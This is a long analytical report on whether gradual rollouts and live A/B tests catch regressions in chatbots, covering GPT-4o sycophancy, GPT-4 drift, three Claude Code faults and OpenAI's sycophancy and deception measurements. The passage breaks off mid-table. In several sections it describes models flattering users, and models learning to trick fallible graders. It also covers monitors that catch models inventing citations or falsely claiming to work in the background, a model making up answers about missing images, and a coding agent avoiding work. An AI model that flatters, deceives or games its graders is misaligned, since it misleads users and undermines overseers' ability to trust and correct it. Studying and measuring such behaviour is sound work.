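Part of the resentment may have come from the change itself. Kohavi and colleagues describe a primacy effect, in which experienced users of a website do worse with a new layout until they get used to it, giving the old version an unfair advantage. They suggest comparing the versions only among new users, who aren't used to the old one. For a chatbot, this would exclude the people who felt they had lost a friend. It probably wouldn't remove the preference for flattery, since the 500 people in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment had no history with any of the three chatbots and most still picked the affirming one.

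### Waiting longer, or asking a different question

Defenders of live testing can answer that this evidence is a reason not to rely on users' immediate reactions, and that a company should measure whether users are still satisfied months later, much as OpenAI promised to do after the April rollback.

In one experiment on the Bing search engine, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and three months later their behavior had not fully returned to its earlier level. This is some evidence that retention can reflect serious harm to a product's quality, at least when users recognize the harm.

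There is much less evidence that retention would expose flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, dropout did not differ significantly between the affirming group and the other chatbot groups, but this is a weak test because the researchers paid a bonus for finishing. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to a flattering or a plainer chatbot for many months. Kohavi and colleagues also found that long tests rarely reverse a result. They found no experiment in which a clearly positive effect became clearly negative, or the reverse, as users got used to the change.

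Return rates, measured as sessions per user, are also hard to estimate precisely. A longer test makes most metrics more precise because it includes more people. But Kohavi and colleagues found that differences between individuals in sessions per user grew faster than the average did, which canceled out this benefit, so the margin of error hardly changed over a month. To halve it, a company would need about four times as many users on the new version each day, and a canary is meant to keep that number small.

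Another suggestion is to ask for ratings later, when people have had time to act on the advice. Sharma and colleagues found low ratings after apparent harm, which seems to support this. But they often identified those cases because the user had expressed regret, and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The finding doesn't show how a random group of users would answer a week later. Delayed ratings would also miss people who still hold a false belief and are grateful for it.

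A company could instead look at what users did and how it turned out, which is at least practical because people do act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to Sharma and colleagues, that trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. A company that counted only how many people followed the advice would have missed this lack of benefit. It might also have favored a more flattering version, since people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study expressed stronger intentions to act on the affirming chatbot's advice.

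Outcomes can take a long time to appear, and users may misread them. A man who invests in a failing restaurant may not lose his money for two years. A woman who ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice may never find out that an apology would have saved it, and she may say the advice worked well.

Changing the question can help without any delay. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between a model's original answers and those of a retrained version. They favored the original when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained version more often, but not significantly more than half the time. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the affirming chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but the two did about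 equally well on practical advice and new perspectives. In both experiments, a narrower question removed the advantage of the more pleasant answers but did not put the alternative clearly ahead.

After three weeks, people who had used the affirming version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance but labeled it exploratory, so it needs repeating. It is still the most promising result, because users' survey answers about their lives, rather than about the chatbot, counted against the version that users rated more highly.

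By a standard rule of thumb, a company would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, which would be a tiny canary release for ChatGPT. But everyone in the study talked to the chatbot about personal problems four times a week. If only one in ten of the company's users did so and the rest were unaffected, the average difference would be a tenth as large, and the company would need about 40,000 completed surveys from each group.

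## Complaints of slow decline: GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026

People liked the flattering GPT-4o when they tried it. After updates to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026, however, users complained for weeks that the models had become worse, while the companies' own tests showed nothing clear. Anthropic eventually found that its users were right.

### GPT-4 in 2023

By July 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions the same questions, as OpenAI still offered both to developers. In their first draft, they reported as the headline result that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

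Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking for divisors, so the test had detected a change in the model's usual guess rather than a loss of skill.

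They distinguished a model's capability, which it acquires in its long, expensive first stage of training, from its behavior, which developers often adjust afterward at much lower cost. A prompt that used to bring out a capability may stop working even though the model still has that capability. They added that this is little comfort to someone whose prompts no longer work.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two teams probably disagree because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even. The March version could recognize the even numbers as composite from their last digit.

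The results for code were harder to interpret. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. These marks help a chat window display code neatly, but they stop a program from running it. With the extra text removed, the share of correct answers had risen from 52% to 70%, so the update helped people who read the code in a chat window even though it broke software that ran the code automatically.

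A canary release would have easily detected these changes. GPT-4's average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to four, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. But engineers would still have had to decide whether the new behavior was worse. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score had risen from 1.2% to 37.8%, mostly because it now followed the format the surrounding software required. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

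A second wave of complaints came late in the year, when users said GPT-4 had become "lazy" and gave incomplete answers, particularly to requests for code. OpenAI replied on December 8 that it had not updated the model since November 11. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reprinted, the company said that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice such patterns. It added the next day that it tested new models with offline evaluations and online A/B tests, then tried to make "a data driven decision" about whether the new model was better for real users.

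If the laziness was real and the model had not changed, the fault was probably already there in November and went undetected in those A/B tests. OpenAI evidently thought there was something to fix, because Altman announced two months later that the problem should have eased (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*). OpenAI does not seem to have published a cause or any measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the complaint was justified.

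Some observers suspected that the models had hardly declined. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws as the novelty wore off. OpenAI could have tested this with a control group by keeping, say, a random tenth of its users on the March version without telling them. The novelty would have worn off for them too, so if they complained as often as everyone else, the update probably didn't cause the complaints.

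### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads and edits a user's files, runs commands and checks the results, often over many steps. In March and April 2026, a growing number of its users said it had become careless and forgetful. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to answer, on the record, its specific questions about the complaints. Some users later said the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit".

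Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 23. It attributed the complaints to three changes to the software around the model. The model itself had not changed, and developers who used it directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | Purpose | Went live | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | March 4 | April 7 |
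| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumes a session | Faster, cheaper resumption | March 26 | April 10 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | Shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic does not mention giving any of the three to a small share of customers first. Its employees did use Claude Code before each release, but many had a different build from the public one.

### Lower effort and shorter waits

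Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much work the model does on a request, including how many files it reads, how many steps it takes and how long it thinks (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their allowance too quickly.

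In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company made it the default and showed users a dialog explaining why. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium. The company restored the higher default in April and now calls the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

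This change would have passed a canary that used the usual metrics. Latency, one of the two measures Google picked for its example service, improved. Token use fell, and so did cost. Anthropic might even have concluded that users who stayed on medium were satisfied, although most people leave default settings alone.

A measure of task success might not have stopped the change either, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort scored slightly lower and had accepted this. An average can also hide large losses for a few users. Suppose 90% of tasks are routine and go just as well at medium effort, while success on the other 10%, the hard ones, falls from 50% to 35%. The overall success rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but it falls by 15 points for an engineer who gives Claude Code only hard problems. Anthropic would have had to separate the results by difficulty to see this. It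 would then have had to decide how much slower the service could be for everyone else to help that engineer.

### The bug that kept deleting Claude's reasoning

Each time a user sends a message, the model receives the conversation so far, normally including its own earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers store the processed text temporarily in a cache to avoid processing it all again. When a session sits idle for a while, the servers clear its cache to make room for others, and the next message is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team. A user who returned after an hour to a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

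Anthropic wanted to make this cheaper by deleting old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it:

1. The user returned to an idle session and sent a message. Claude Code told the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning.
2. That instruction stayed in force for the rest of the session, so every later turn discarded the reasoning from the turn before.
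3. If the user sent another message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, this counted as a new turn, and Claude lost the reasoning behind the work it was doing.

Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, because the cache depends on earlier text staying the same and the bug kept changing it. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

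Of the three changes, a conventional canary had the best chance of catching this one, because the bad behavior came with an operational symptom, an increase in cache misses. If 5% of requests normally miss the cache, and the 10% of requests that come from affected sessions now all miss, the overall miss rate would rise from 5% to 14.5%. An engineer who saw that rise in the canary but not in the control could stop the release without having to judge whether Claude's memory had gotten worse.

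But the canary would have had to run long enough for enough users to return to an hour-old session. Google's automated service can evaluate a canary from five minutes of data, and few users would have returned in that time.

It would also have needed enough affected sessions. Anthropic called stale sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's explanation, had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. However, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If only 1% of requests came from affected sessions, the rate of cache misses in the example would rise from 5% to about 6%. Anthropic could easily overlook that increase on a graph of the whole service, but with enough traffic it could still detect it by comparing a canary with a control.

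Before release, the bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. While investigating, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better review may catch some faults of this kind before they reach customers.

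### A line in the prompt

Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested the line internally for several weeks, and its usual evaluations had shown no decline.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. With many evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, but a similar drop in two models is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic removed the line on April 20. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who said that some instructions to be brief remained afterward.

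A loss of this size is hard to see in a small test. If the line reduced task success from 70% to 67%, Anthropic would need about 3,800 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If "3%" means 3% of the original score, success would fall only to 67.9%, and Anthropic would need about 7,600 tasks in each group. With 500 separate tasks in each group, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, as large as the loss itself. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the error, but a modest set of evaluations could still easily miss the decline.

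A canary of a popular product would reach several thousand tasks quickly, but Anthropic would have to infer whether each task succeeded from signs such as whether the tests passed or the user undid the edit. These signs are less reliable than the grading in an offline evaluation, and the noise they add would increase the number of tasks required.

The new line also went out with a new model, so a canary comparing the whole release with the previous one would have measured their combined effect. If the model improved task success by five points and the line reduced it by three, the release would have appeared two points better, and nobody would have had a reason to look further. To isolate the line's effect, Anthropic would have needed a group that got Opus 4.7 without the line. It could also have looked at people who kept using Opus 4.6, since they got the line without the new model.

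### Why the cause was hard to find

Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic wrote that the changes together "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation" because they affected different groups of users on different schedules.

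By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for the 12 days from March 26 to April 7. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting, people with the caching bug still had a forgetful assistant, so an engineer watching the complaints might have concluded that the effort setting had never been the problem.

Complaints also lag behind faults. None of the three changes was live between April 10 and April 16, yet Fortune reported on the complaints on April 14, and Axios published *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) on April 16. Some users may not have installed the fix yet, and others were presumably still describing problems from the previous month. A company that relied on the volume of complaints would have thought the fault was continuing.

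A control group would have helped a great deal with this, which is the best argument for canaries in this case. Suppose users normally complain about two sessions in 1,000 and a faulty change raises this to three. On a graph of all users, the increase could be due to new customers, a holiday or an angry Reddit thread. In a canary release, the holiday and the thread would affect both groups. With 50,000 sessions in each group, the company would expect about 100 complaints from the control and 150 from the canary, a gap of roughly three standard errors.

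Random assignment can also separate the effects of several changes at once, if the company assigns users to each change independently. For example, if half of the users with the caching change had medium effort, so would half of those without it, and comparing the two groups would still be fair. The method fails when one change alters the effect of another, which is a good reason for Google's advice to run one canary at a time.

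The change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the caching bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when it tested the public build. A separate message-queue experiment, which ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A canary limited to the command line might have missed the caching bug, which could then have appeared when someone altered the display.

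### An audit from outside

On April 2, three weeks before Anthropic's explanation, Stella Laurenzo filed a long complaint on Claude Code's public issue page. Laurenzo is a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, and her team used dozens of Claude Code sessions at once to write low-level software. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she had Opus 4.6 analyze the logs of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls.

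She measured, among other things, how many files Claude read for each file it edited. A careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing anything, and Claude was doing this less:

- From January 30 to February 12, it read 6.6 files per edit.
- From February 13 to March 7, it read 2.8.
- From March 8 to March 23, it read 2.0.

In the worst period, one edit in three was to a file that Claude had not recently read. The share of changes in which it rewrote a whole file instead of making a small correction had risen from 4.9% to 11.1%. In the team's own messages, "great" became 47% less common and "stop" became 87% more common.

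Laurenzo's colleague Ben Vanik had written a script to catch phrases that suggested Claude was avoiding work, such as "good stopping point". Such phrases triggered it 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. The lack of earlier triggers is evidence of a change only if Vanik was already running the script before March 8 or ran it on old logs, since people usually write such scripts after they notice a problem.

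Cherny replied on April 6 and posted the same answer on the forum Hacker News under the username bcherny. He said that Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users and leaving it out of their saved logs, which could have misled the analysis. He attributed the shallower reasoning to two deliberate changes: medium effort and adaptive thinking, the default since February 9, which lets the model decide how long to think. Asked whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said he did not, although the caching bug had by then been live for over a week.

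The dates only partly support InfoQ's claim that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The biggest fall in files read per edit came in mid-February, before any of the three changes, and the published counts end three days before the caching bug began. Lower effort may have contributed to the smaller fall in March. Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's explanation does not mention, is a plausible cause of the February fall, especially since Cherny acknowledged on Hacker News that it was giving some turns too little reasoning.

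The audit also had no control group. It covered one team, whose work and use of Claude Code changed over those weeks. The team sent about as many prompts in March as in February, but its requests to the model increased 80-fold. Laurenzo blamed much of the increase on Claude's floundering, though some came from a decision to run more sessions. Harder projects could also have changed how often Claude read files.

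Her measures would be much more informative in a canary, where Anthropic could compare two random groups of users instead of two months of one team's work. A program can count files read per edit without understanding the code, and comparing that count between the groups would probably have revealed the switch to medium effort very quickly. But lower effort is supposed to mean reading fewer files, so engineers might have taken the drop as proof that the change was working. They would have needed evidence that the unread files mattered, such as a rise in edits that users later undid.

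### Soak periods and gradual rollouts

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. For any change that "could trade off against intelligence", it would add soak periods (fixed periods during which a change stays at one stage), a wider set of evaluations and gradual rollouts, "so we catch issues earlier".

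Anthropic already had some practice with limited releases. In Laurenzo's logs, the share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% to 100% between March 5 and March 12. That looks like a staged rollout, although her team's machines may have updated on different days. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic had tried a change to its subscription plans on about 2% of new customers. Anthropic promised to apply the same kind of caution to changes that might make Claude less capable.

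This supports the claim that ordinary rollout practice would help, since a company that had just studied its own failures in detail chose it as part of the remedy. But it is still a plan, announced in an apology to customers, and it would have affected the three changes differently. A soak period of a few days would have given the caching bug time to appear. The effort setting had more than a month of public use, and complaints began soon after the release, so Anthropic lacked a rule for weighing those complaints against shorter waits. The length limits had already been through weeks of internal testing, and more time with the same evaluations would probably have given the same result.

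The wording of the promise could also leave a gap. Engineers saw the caching change as a way to save time and money, and if it had worked as designed, they might have seen no tradeoff with intelligence. A rule that applies only to changes that look risky would miss bugs in those that look harmless. Anthropic could avoid this by gradually rolling out every change to what the model receives, though this would slow releases.

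Users did more than any metric to expose these faults. Anthropic said that the people who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online had "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". A gradual rollout would let the company sort such reports by version, but it would still depend on users to write them. A user quoted by InfoQ noted that a decline is much harder to catch in automated work, where it may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

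More than seven months later, there seems to be no public record of how well the soak periods and gradual rollouts have worked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's later account of a different part of its process, which is how the team reviews code now that Claude writes roughly 90% of it. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. To judge the rollouts, outsiders would need to know which changes Anthropic stopped partway, which measurements led it to stop them, and which changes it released fully and then had to withdraw.

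## GPT-5 in August 2025: measuring flattery in a live test

Customers noticed the decline in Claude Code before it showed up in any metric. OpenAI had more success in the summer of 2025, when it tested GPT-5 against GPT-4o and counted sycophantic answers directly, which it had not done before releasing the April update.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model on August 7, reports two sets of results. For the offline evaluation, OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response, then scored the answers for sycophancy, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040.

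The other results came from early A/B tests in ChatGPT. In a random sample of answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

This seems to be the best public evidence that a live test can detect a change in a chatbot's character. A small group got the new model first, and a measure OpenAI was watching showed the difference. The change was an improvement, but if OpenAI had been replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the same measure would have risen to between three and four times its earlier level.

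The offline score fell by 64%, close to the live reductions, which suggests that the fixed messages represented ordinary use fairly well. But if OpenAI used the same judge for both, the offline and live scores would share its errors.

OpenAI called the live figures preliminary and left out the sample size, the judge's accuracy and the actual share of sycophantic answers. Without that share, a 75% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of answers with GPT-4o to 5% with GPT-5, or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI also didn't publish a limit that GPT-5 had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

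### From a sample of answers to a rate

OpenAI has not described its procedure in detail, but a measurement of this kind generally works as follows:

1. Engineers randomly assign users to the old or new version and draw a random sample of answers from each group, along with the conversation that led up to each answer.
2. Staff write a rubric, a set of rules for what counts as sycophantic.
3. A model judge labels each answer by the rubric, without any information about which version wrote it.
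4. People label some of the same answers. If they often disagree with the judge, staff revise its instructions and try again.
5. Engineers compare the share of sycophantic answers in the two groups.

Whether an answer counts as sycophantic doesn't depend on what the user thinks of it. If a chatbot praises a man's plan to put his savings into a failing restaurant, the answer counts even if the praise annoys him.

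Anthropic published the main criteria of such a rubric in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

A judge needs to see the earlier conversation to apply some of these criteria. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. A judge that read only the last reply might have found nothing wrong.

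### How far to trust the judge

OpenAI did publish a check on another of its model judges, one that searched the web for factual errors in the models' answers. People independently assessed claims from those answers and agreed with the judge 75% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the share of claims marked correct. If the judge and the people had each marked 85% of the claims correct at random, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). Agreement of 75% would be much more impressive if each had marked only half of the claims correct.

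People aren't a perfect standard either. When OpenAI examined the disagreements between the judge and people, it found that the judge tended to correctly identify more factual errors. Someone can settle a disagreement about a date or a dosage by looking it up, but they can't look up whether a chatbot praised a first novel too much.

Simple agreement is even less useful when the fault is uncommon. If 9% of conversations are sycophantic, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect human rater 91% of the time. Engineers therefore often report precision, the share of flagged answers that have the fault, and recall, the share of faulty answers that the judge flags. OpenAI estimated 81% precision and 84% recall for a monitor that looked for deception in its models' written reasoning.

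A judge with errors like these can still be good enough to compare two versions. Suppose sycophancy falls from 10% of answers to 3%, and the judge catches 80% of sycophantic answers but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag 9.8% of the old version's answers and 4.3% of the new one's, so the measured reduction will be 56% instead of 70%. The errors make the improvement look smaller, but if the judge is equally accurate with both versions, they can't make it look as if sycophancy fell when it didn't.

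A better score may not mean that a new version flatters users less. A judge might treat emojis and exclamation marks as signs of flattery, for example, so a version with a more sober style would score better even if it endorsed just as many bad plans.

The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar suspected problem. In tests based on typical ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.5 seemed to make up facts more often than the previous model. But OpenAI thought its method of removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms, perhaps at different rates for the two models.

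Judges can also make a harmless change look like a regression. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing forbidden content, which its policies allow. A canary release that rolled back automatically based on this judge's scores could have withdrawn a model because of a grading mistake.

OpenAI found that mistake because it was investigating a bad score. A mistake that made the new model look better would be less likely to be investigated, so people should also read some of the answers the judge passed.

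### One subject inside the average

Anthropic's study shows how much sycophancy can vary by subject. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 6% of these, or roughly 38,000, users asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job or what to do about a partner.

The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 25% = 3%, out of 9%). The average rate for all subjects other than relationships works out to about 6.8%.

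With those figures as a starting point, suppose an update makes Claude more sycophantic about relationships and slightly less so about everything else:

| Subject | Share of guidance conversations | Sycophantic before | Sycophantic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 35% |
| Everything else | 88% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| All guidance | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

A dashboard with only the last row would show no change, even though one more person in every ten who asked about a relationship would get a sycophantic conversation.

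The problem would be hard to see in a sample of all conversations, even if nothing else improved. Only about 0.7% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample were requests for relationship guidance (0.06 × 0.12), so a ten-point rise among them would raise the overall rate by less than a tenth of a point.

OpenAI measured the 69% and 75% reductions in flattery on a random sample of answers, and broke the results down only by free and paying users. GPT-5 could have improved much less on some subjects, or even become worse on one, without much effect on either figure.

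A company can avoid this by sorting conversations by subject and sampling more heavily where bad advice does the most harm. Sorting them in other ways, such as by whether the user pushes back, may be just as useful. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the guidance conversations in which people pushed back, twice the rate in the rest. People pushed back most often about relationships, which helps explain the high rate of sycophancy in those conversations.

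Each extra division also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a company checks 20 subjects, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, it should expect about one false alarm per release.

Anthropic was studying models already in service, so it had no canary and control to compare. It used what it learned to write artificial relationship conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7. It then tested the new model by giving it parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting their replies as its own. In this deliberately difficult test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the two models. A live test of two versions that differed only in that data could have measured its effect.

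### Naming the fault first

A judge is most reliable at finding faults that its instructions describe. OpenAI tested this with a monitor that reads the work of its internal AI coding agents and rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. Engineers took examples of severity 3, removed the description of the relevant type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, and ran it again. The monitor still rated 95% of the examples at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Because staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4, they would probably have missed more than half of these examples.

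This result is mildly encouraging, because the monitor usually detected a problem even without a description of it. But the weaker rating might not have led to any action. OpenAI released the April update even though its testers felt that it was slightly off. The company said it was developing further checks to alert reviewers to unusual cases with low ratings.

Measuring sycophancy would not have revealed Grok's remarks about South Africa or Claude Code's forgetfulness. A company that adds a judge after each incident will be ready if the same kind of incident recurs, but it will still need people to read conversations without looking for a particular fault.

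Even when a company knows which trait it wants to measure, the rubric reflects its view of how a chatbot should behave. Suppose someone tells Claude that a dream was a message from their late grandmother and asks what to do about it. Some people would want Claude to mention other explanations, while others would find that rude and beside the point. Anthropic's criteria include a willingness to push back, so some of the 38% for spirituality may be answers that many people would consider polite.

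OpenAI's rubric is harder to assess because the company did not publish it. After the April update, OpenAI had said that sycophancy included answers that fueled anger or urged people to act on impulse, but it did not say whether the judge for GPT-5 checked for these. Willison similarly complained that the safety document for GPT-5.1 gave "vanishingly little detail" about what one of OpenAI's benchmarks tested.

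A sycophancy count also can't detect answers that are needlessly harsh or dismissive. A chatbot that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI would have needed a second count, of harsh or dismissive answers, to check whether they were right.

### Training on the score

OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5. It scored the model's responses to conversations typical of ChatGPT. OpenAI considered training changes more effective than system prompt edits, its first remedy in April.

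If the judge in the live test resembled the one used in training, the test could miss the same flattery that training missed. GPT-5 may have learned to avoid whatever the judge recognized as sycophancy. When asked about the restaurant investment, it could stop calling the man brave and instead reply calmly that the timing makes sense and that family businesses often recover from a few slow years. The advice would be as bad as before, but a judge that looked for effusive praise would pass it.

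In the same document, OpenAI warned that models can learn to trick fallible graders during training because success earns a high reward. OpenAI did not disclose whether it had used the same judge to train and test GPT-5.

OpenAI was more open about a similar weakness in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. Some of the tests in the card involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. OpenAI took these tests from the same data as the training examples, so it cautioned that high scores did not show how the model would handle new attacks.

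Some independent evidence suggests that GPT-5 improved. Outside researchers, who did not rely on OpenAI's sycophancy score, found that it did better than GPT-4o in simulated mental health crises. The complaints about its coldness are weaker evidence, because they show that its tone changed but not that its advice got better.

A company can guard against this problem by keeping one judge and a set of human-labeled answers out of training and using them only to decide on releases. It would still need to replace them from time to time, because repeatedly choosing the version with the best score also favors models that happen to suit the judge.

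### Later live measurements

OpenAI does not seem to have published another live measurement of sycophancy since August 2025. In November, however, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included early results from A/B tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot).

GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5 in both offline and live tests. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the live result, because responses that encourage emotional reliance are very rare and its A/B tests are fairly small. It released the model, noting that it still did better than the August version of GPT-5. The release may have been reasonable given such weak evidence, but the August version was an easier standard to meet because OpenAI had improved GPT-5 since then.

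In December, OpenAI published its most informative live comparison. It ran monitors on large samples of A/B test traffic from before the release of GPT-5.2 Thinking, looking for deception such as inventing citations or claiming to work in the background when it wasn't. The monitors covered the model's reasoning as well as its answers. They found deception in 1.6% of cases for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

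In August, OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model for deception. The company later described GPT-5.2 as slightly less deceptive than GPT-5 and significantly less deceptive than GPT-5.1, which implies that GPT-5.1 was more deceptive than GPT-5. OpenAI gave no deception figure when it released GPT-5.1.

The monitor may have changed between August and December. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions against comparing scores from different cards because the company's graders and data keep changing. But if the deception figures are roughly comparable, OpenAI released a less honest model in November, and the public found out only when OpenAI used that model as the baseline for the next one.

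GPT-5.2 also shows how an average can hide a problem. Deception in live traffic fell, but the model did much worse on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. When the question also demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, the model made up an answer 89% of the time, up from 34% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI explained that the model put following the format ahead of saying that it had no image. Such requests are presumably rare in ordinary use, so they would have had little effect on the live rate.

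OpenAI's 2026 reports on its everyday chat models give less detail about live tests. In March, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm in offline evaluations but showed no increase in undesirable responses in live experiments. OpenAI again reported no increase in live experiments in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and in its August report on GPT-5.6, this time for mental health and emotional reliance as well as self-harm. None of the three reports gives figures from the live experiments. In each, OpenAI promised to investigate the differences between its offline and live results, but neither of the later reports explains the differences found earlier.

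The offline and live results could both be correct. OpenAI had explained in November that its offline evaluations focus on near-worst cases, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. A new model could handle those worse while most conversations stayed the same. The live experiments could also have been too small to detect the harm. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the number of conversations or the margin of error.

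## Rare harms: how many users a canary needs

OpenAI's live test of GPT-5.1 produced uncertain results on emotional reliance, partly because bad replies were rare and the test was small. Flattery is common enough for a few thousand replies to reveal a change, but the most serious harms affect so few users that a canary can miss even a large increase by chance.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress and attachment

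OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted these percentages into numbers of people.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
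|---|---|---|---|
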